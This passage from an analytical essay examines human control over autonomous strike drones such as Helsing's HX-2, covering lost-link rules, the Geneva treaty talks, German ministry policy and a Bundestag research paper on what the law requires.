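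Brünjes qualified this at the press day. He said Helsing leaves the decision to people on moral grounds, but a full-scale war with Russia or China would be different. If the other side does not share these scruples, an army that cannot match its capabilities may lose, and in his view ethical questions must not cause anyone to lose a war. This does not contradict Scherf, who was talking about what Helsing builds now, but together their statements amount to a policy for present conditions. The remark is Brünjes's, and *The Long Read* does not attribute it to Reil.

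The argument is strong. Suppose jamming cuts off 40 out of 100 drones before anyone has approved their attacks, and the software would have chosen correctly in 38 of those cases. The abort rule then stops 38 good strikes to prevent two bad ones. A commander defending a town that is about to fall will find that very hard to accept, and so may the people who live there.

But jamming creates this dilemma, and would do so even against an enemy who approved each of his own attacks by hand. An unscrupulous enemy might be faster, which matters for shooting down his drones, but his lack of scruples does not make his supply trucks any easier to tell from civilian ones. To show that an army has to copy such an enemy, Brünjes would need to show that no measure short of full autonomy, such as more drones, more operators or links that are harder to jam, can make up the difference.

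The enemy's conduct is also hard to establish. Asked at the CA-1's unveiling what such an aircraft might reveal about adversaries' capabilities, Reil said it was impossible to know what autonomous software they were developing, and cited similar Chinese aircraft at a recent military parade as a reason for urgency. He was arguing for deterrence, but this uncertainty is also a problem for a rule that lets an army remove the human once its enemy has done so, because a drone that attacks by itself looks much like one with a distant operator. Armies would end up removing the human on suspicion, which would give their enemies more reason to suspect them.

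Something like this may already be happening in Ukraine. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that autonomous weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, and Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) describes a Russian drone whose AI picked its own target. But the swarm that attacked near Bakhmut two years earlier was Ukrainian, and a Russian officer could cite that attack to make the same argument as Brünjes.

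A bigger war would still be fought near kindergartens. The German army plans to start equipping its armoured brigade in Lithuania with HX-2 drones in 2027. If Russia attacked there, the drones would search for trucks on Lithuanian roads, among the civilians they were supposed to defend and probably during an evacuation. The duty to spare civilians still applies when the enemy ignores it.

The most defensible case for attacks without individual approval is a column of tanks crossing an evacuated strip of border. Köhler has suggested something similar, deploying large numbers of HX-2s along borders as a shield against invading land forces. Civilians do not drive tanks, and software is less likely to confuse a tank with a tractor than one truck with another. A rule for that case would have to specify the kind of target, the area, the hours and how the army knows that the civilians have left,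 but not how the enemy's drones choose their targets.

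## The treaty debate and Germany's new rules, 2025 and 2026

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons favour a two-track approach, which the Bundestag research service summarised in November 2026. One track would ban autonomous weapons that carry an unacceptable risk of breaking the law of armed conflict, including unpredictable ones and ones that target people directly. The other would restrict the rest by limiting the kinds of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch both argue for similar rules.

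The ban would cover the swarm that hunted soldiers near Bakhmut. A drone whose software searches for army trucks would probably fall under the restrictions, because it targets vehicles rather than people, even though the strike also kills the driver.

The United States and Russia want fewer restrictions on autonomous weapons. The best argument for their position is that existing law already covers these weapons. An army must tell soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions before it attacks. If it can't do so with a particular weapon, it may not use that weapon. The German government reasons similarly about its own drones. It told parliament that armed uncrewed systems must meet the same legal requirements as other weapons, according to the Bundestag's *Vorgaben beim Einsatz bewaffneter unbemannter Systeme* (2026).

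But a commander who knows all these duties may still not know whether somebody has to look at the truck first. In *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*, Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs (2021) found fairly broad agreement that people must keep a decisive role in military killing, but no clarity about how to put this into practice. They saw this lack of clarity as one reason the talks had stalled.

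Reil has no known public position on a treaty. In October 2025 he called for Europe to decide how much autonomy it accepts, which it could do through a treaty, a common European rule or separate national decisions. Helsing leaves such decisions to democracies, so the rules its customers write matter a great deal.

### Two more years of talks

The expert group in Geneva had a mandate from 2024 to 2026 to draft the elements of a framework, and it worked from a single text that it kept revising. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 states that the text was a good enough basis for negotiations. The group finished a year later, after talks that ran through the night. Fersen (2026) reports in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* that the states adopted a non-binding document by consensus, and that the United States and Russia pressed for softer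 wording until the end. The United States mainly wanted leeway on the exercise of human judgement. Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, said the final hours had considerably diluted three years of work.

According to *German drones in Lithuania could collide with international law* (Monroy, 2026), the document describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technical components that together can identify, select and engage a target without needing human involvement. The word "can" is ambiguous. If the description covers whatever a weapon is capable of, the HX-2 may fall under it, since its software could technically decide to attack. If it covers only how an army uses the weapon, an approval step excludes the HX-2, though a software update could quickly change that.

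Before the review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Germany was not among them. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations. On 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". *Maschine am Abzug* (Rohrbach, 2026) had described the week as perhaps the last chance to ban automated killing.

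The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block an agreement, but the countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did in the 1990s with anti-personnel mines. The United States and Russia never joined the mine treaty, and Lithuania, where Germany is sending its first strike drones, left it at the end of 2025 because it feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major military powers could still bind Helsing's European customers, but some might leave it when they felt most threatened.

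### Germany separates control from interaction

In 2020 the German government told parliament that a human must decide on, control and answer for "the deployment as such with its limits and conditions", and that the decision to use lethal force and the responsibility for it must remain with a human. Eckert (2026), in *Autonome Waffen*, an investigation for the newsroom CORRECTIV, compares this answer with the new AI concept of the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. The concept commits Germany to "context-appropriate" human judgement and control, a looser standard under which the human role varies with the weapon and the situation. It also says that human control is not the same as human interaction.

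That sentence is logically hard to fault. An exhausted operator who clicks "approve" forty times has very little control over the weapon, despite interacting with it each time. An officer who sends a weapon against one bridge, with a ten-minute limit, has a good deal of control even if he does nothing after launch. The 2020 answer, with its "limits and conditions", already left some room for decisions made in advance, but the ministry now says openly that a person need not act at every step. It does not say which steps still need one. When Eckert asked which decisions in the kill chain a human must make, a spokeswoman replied that the ministry could not give a general answer, but said that the decision to use military force stays with people.

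The ministry gave two examples. In the first, a ship's defence system attacks incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by itself after a human has released it to do so. For missiles and drones, this is the familiar air-defence case, in which the targets are machines and there is little time to respond. But attack boats can have crews and move far more slowly than missiles, so the example also includes a harder case.

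The second example is suppressive fire against enemy positions to rescue isolated soldiers, which the ministry says could take place without further human interaction. Suppressive fire is meant to make the enemy take cover, and even human gunners usually aim it at a position rather than at individuals they have identified. If an officer picks a treeline and software keeps the gun firing at it, little has changed legally. But the people in the treeline may surrender, or the isolated soldiers may run into it. Somebody has to notice and stop the gun, and it is unclear whether the ministry's wording requires anyone to be able to do so.

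Bundesregierung's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), a written answer by the German government in April, distinguishes weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. The government says it rejects the last kind and is still working for an international ban on it, while seeking rules for autonomous functions in general. But few weapons are likely to count as beyond human control. Armies want weapons that they can launch, aim at an area and switch off again. If a limit set before launch counts as control, a drone that attacks any truck in a marked area for an hour could pass as controlled, and the ban would cover almost nothing that an army wants to buy.

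The 2020 wording came close to requiring that an operator approve each attack by weapons Helsing sold to Germany. The new wording allows this as one of several arrangements. In cases like the ministry's two examples, a company rule that a person must approve every attack would be stricter than Germany's.

### Five criteria and two hard cases

Nicole Gohlke, a member of parliament for the Left Party, asked the Bundestag's research service what the law requires of human control. The service finished its paper on 6 November 2026 and stresses that its papers do not represent the Bundestag's view. The paper covers lethal autonomous weapons in general, so applying its five criteria to strike drones takes some further reasoning. The criteria are hardest to apply when the link fails after an operator has approved an attack, or when one operator supervises twenty drones whose links all work.

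The operator can meet the first criterion, having information about the system and understanding it, even if the link breaks, because she can learn beforehand what the drone will do. She has to know whether it will look for the truck she approved or accept any similar truck, and what it will do if it finds neither. With twenty drones, she also has to know how they affect one another, such as whether a second drone takes over a target that the first has missed. Some of this knowledge has to come from the manufacturer. When opposition members asked whether the Bundeswehr requires firms such as Helsing to disclose their source code, the German government replied only that it makes provision for key technologies in its contracts.

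The predictability of an attack depends on traffic as much as on the drone's software. Suppose civilian vehicles pass along a road at random, one every ten minutes on average. The chance that at least one appears within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/10). If the link fails 16 seconds before impact, about the time an HX-2 needs for its last kilometre, the chance is just under 3%. If it fails 2 minutes 45 seconds before impact, at a distance of 10 km, the chance is about 24%. For a drone that circles for an hour, it is over 99%. The drone may not hit a vehicle that appears, but the operator did not know about that vehicle when she approved the attack.

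An operator may reasonably accept this risk for one drone, but the same calculation gives a much higher risk for a large attack. If twenty drones attack on twenty such roads, and each is alone for only its last 16 seconds, the chance that a civilian vehicle appears in front of at least one is about 41%.

An operator can monitor a drone and step in only while the link works. If it fails, she can only hope for the rest of the flight that nothing has changed. When she is monitoring twenty drones with working links, she can step in only with those she happens to be watching.

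The fourth criterion is that interventions must take effect. After a link failure, only the drone itself can break off the attack, so somebody has to program the conditions for that in advance. A button that stops all twenty drones is easy to build, but an operator who doubts one target would find it hard to press because she would also have to give up the other nineteen. She needs to be able to stop a single drone quickly, and early enough for it to turn away.

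The log shows who approved the attack, with or without a link, and who was in charge of the twenty drones, so attribution of responsibility seems the easiest criterion to meet. But the person identified may be only what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The government was asked who bears responsibility under international law if a software fault leads an autonomous system to attack civilians. It said that a legal assessment was possible only case by case. That is correct, but of little use to an operator who wants to know before her shift what she may have to answer for.

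The Bundestag paper has good reason to treat swarms separately, because drones that coordinate among themselves add a further problem. *The more than human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) describes widespread scepticism about whether armies can use robot swarms in line with the law of armed conflict and keep people accountable, and notes that other writers see swarms as undermining meaningful human control. Drones that operate separately can be tested one at a time, but in a swarm each drone reacts to its neighbours, so a small error in one may redirect several others, and a test of a single drone will not reveal this. However, a swarm could help when links are jammed, if a drone that still has a link can pass a stop command to those that have lost theirs.

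### What the Bundestag paper allows after a lost link

German media drew nearly opposite conclusions from the paper. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Bundestags-Gutachten sieht Bedenken bei Bundeswehr-Kamikazedrohnen*, which relays a report in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, launching the mission and defining the target is not enough control, and the law allows attacks without a data link only within very narrow bounds. The paper gives remote desert and the high seas as examples of where such attacks might be allowed. Monroy adds that, according to the researchers, armies cannot currently use automated target identification and selection lawfully without human intervention, because algorithms lack the "contextual understanding" needed to decide what counts as a legitimate target.

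The defence journalist Thomas Wiegold read the study differently. Wiegold (2026), in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*, quotes its conclusion that autonomous functions are not unlawful in themselves and that the law does not prescribe which decisions a human must take part in. The attack only has to comply with the law, whoever or whatever decided on it. How much human intervention that takes depends mainly on the state of the technology and the performance of the particular weapon.

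In the passages that Wiegold quotes, a weapon can also remain under human control after losing its link, but only under strict conditions. It must be limited to one specific target that somebody identified beforehand, rather than a general target profile. It may act alone only within an extremely small radius and for an extremely short time. When the time runs out or the weapon leaves its area, it must switch itself off or return safely. Its behaviour must stay predictable even if a sensor fails. People must also be able to forecast well enough what will happen in the area, and to establish before the mission that the attack will probably be lawful.

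Frank Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich who for a time took part in the Geneva talks as an expert, concludes that strike drones pose no control problem if soldiers use them correctly. (Wiegold discloses that he and Sauer present a podcast together.) Sauer seems right about an operator who approves one tank in open country and loses the link ten seconds before impact. But his conclusion depends heavily on what counts as correct use. An operator who gives a drone a type of vehicle to attack and lets it circle for hours has defined a target and launched a mission, which is reportedly too little by the paper's standard. The two readings conflict less than they seem to because they concern different attacks.

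The paper's conditions would still be hard for the German brigade in Lithuania to meet. In November 2026 the brigade tested about 100 strike drones, including HX-2s, with plaster instead of explosives. They dived on tanks in a training area, where the army can keep civilians out. A Lithuanian road in wartime is much less like the desert or the high seas than that training area is. Helsing's abort rule, as Simon Brünjes described it, covers a drone that loses contact before anyone has approved its attack. The paper's conditions would also require a limit after approval, perhaps a timer that makes the drone break off if it has not reached its target within thirty seconds.

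Nobody is yet obliged to fit such a timer. The researchers mostly report these conditions as other people's demands, and Germany has no special law on the matter. Gohlke asked the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, to disclose whether real human control up to the moment of impact is possible with the drones from Helsing, Stark and Rheinmetall. It is not possible for the last second or two, as with an artillery shell. It would be more useful to know how many seconds without human control the ministry is prepared to accept, and on what kind of road.

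### Treaty rules or law-abiding machines

Marxsen argues that Germany should push hard for international regulation because the Bundeswehr wants weapons with autonomous capabilities while basic questions about them remain unsettled. States have not managed to ban fully autonomous weapons or agree on a convention for military AI. Germany is spending several billion euros on strike drones, and there is a practical reason to agree on rules before armies buy in bulk, since a limit on how long a drone may fly without a link is cheap to include in a design but expensive to add to thousands of finished drones. Common rules would also ease the fear that an army that keeps its approval step will lose to one that drops it, if each side can check what the other is doing.

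David Omand, a former head of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, has moved the other way and now favours weapons trained to follow the laws of war. The idea has considerable merit. Software does not panic, take revenge or tire, whereas human soldiers have broken the laws of war in every large conflict, often knowingly. A drone that would not attack an ambulance even when its operator ordered it to would save people whom no treaty on human control would have saved.

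How far this can go depends on which law the machine has to follow. Engineers can test whether software distinguishes a tank from a bus, because every test picture has a right answer. Weighing expected harm to civilians against a military advantage is much harder to test. Experienced military lawyers disagree about such cases, and the answer can depend on a commander's plans, which the drone does not have. A sensible first step would be to train weapons' software to block clearly unlawful attacks and still require a person to approve any others. People on both sides of the treaty debate could support this.

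The harder disagreement is about what should happen if the software becomes good enough to work without a person. The Bundestag researchers read the law as requiring less human intervention as weapons improve. AI is advancing so fast that a judgement about what algorithms can't do now may not hold for long. Many campaigners would object even to a flawless machine, because they think a person should make the decision to kill another person. Better test results can't settle that objection, which is a good reason for governments to decide the question openly instead of letting the answer depend on each new version of the software.

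In the Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026, a Russian drone's AI reportedly chose the object it hit. Supporters of a treaty can cite the strike as evidence that such weapons already kill civilians while diplomats discuss definitions. Sceptics can answer that the law already forbids attacks on civilians, and that Russia blocked the negotiations and would probably not have kept to a treaty. The case is also a warning about Omand's idea, because a weapon complies with the laws of war only if its makers and users want it to. It is unclear whether the drone's software misidentified the object or did what its users had set it to do. A better classifier would help only if the software misidentified the object.
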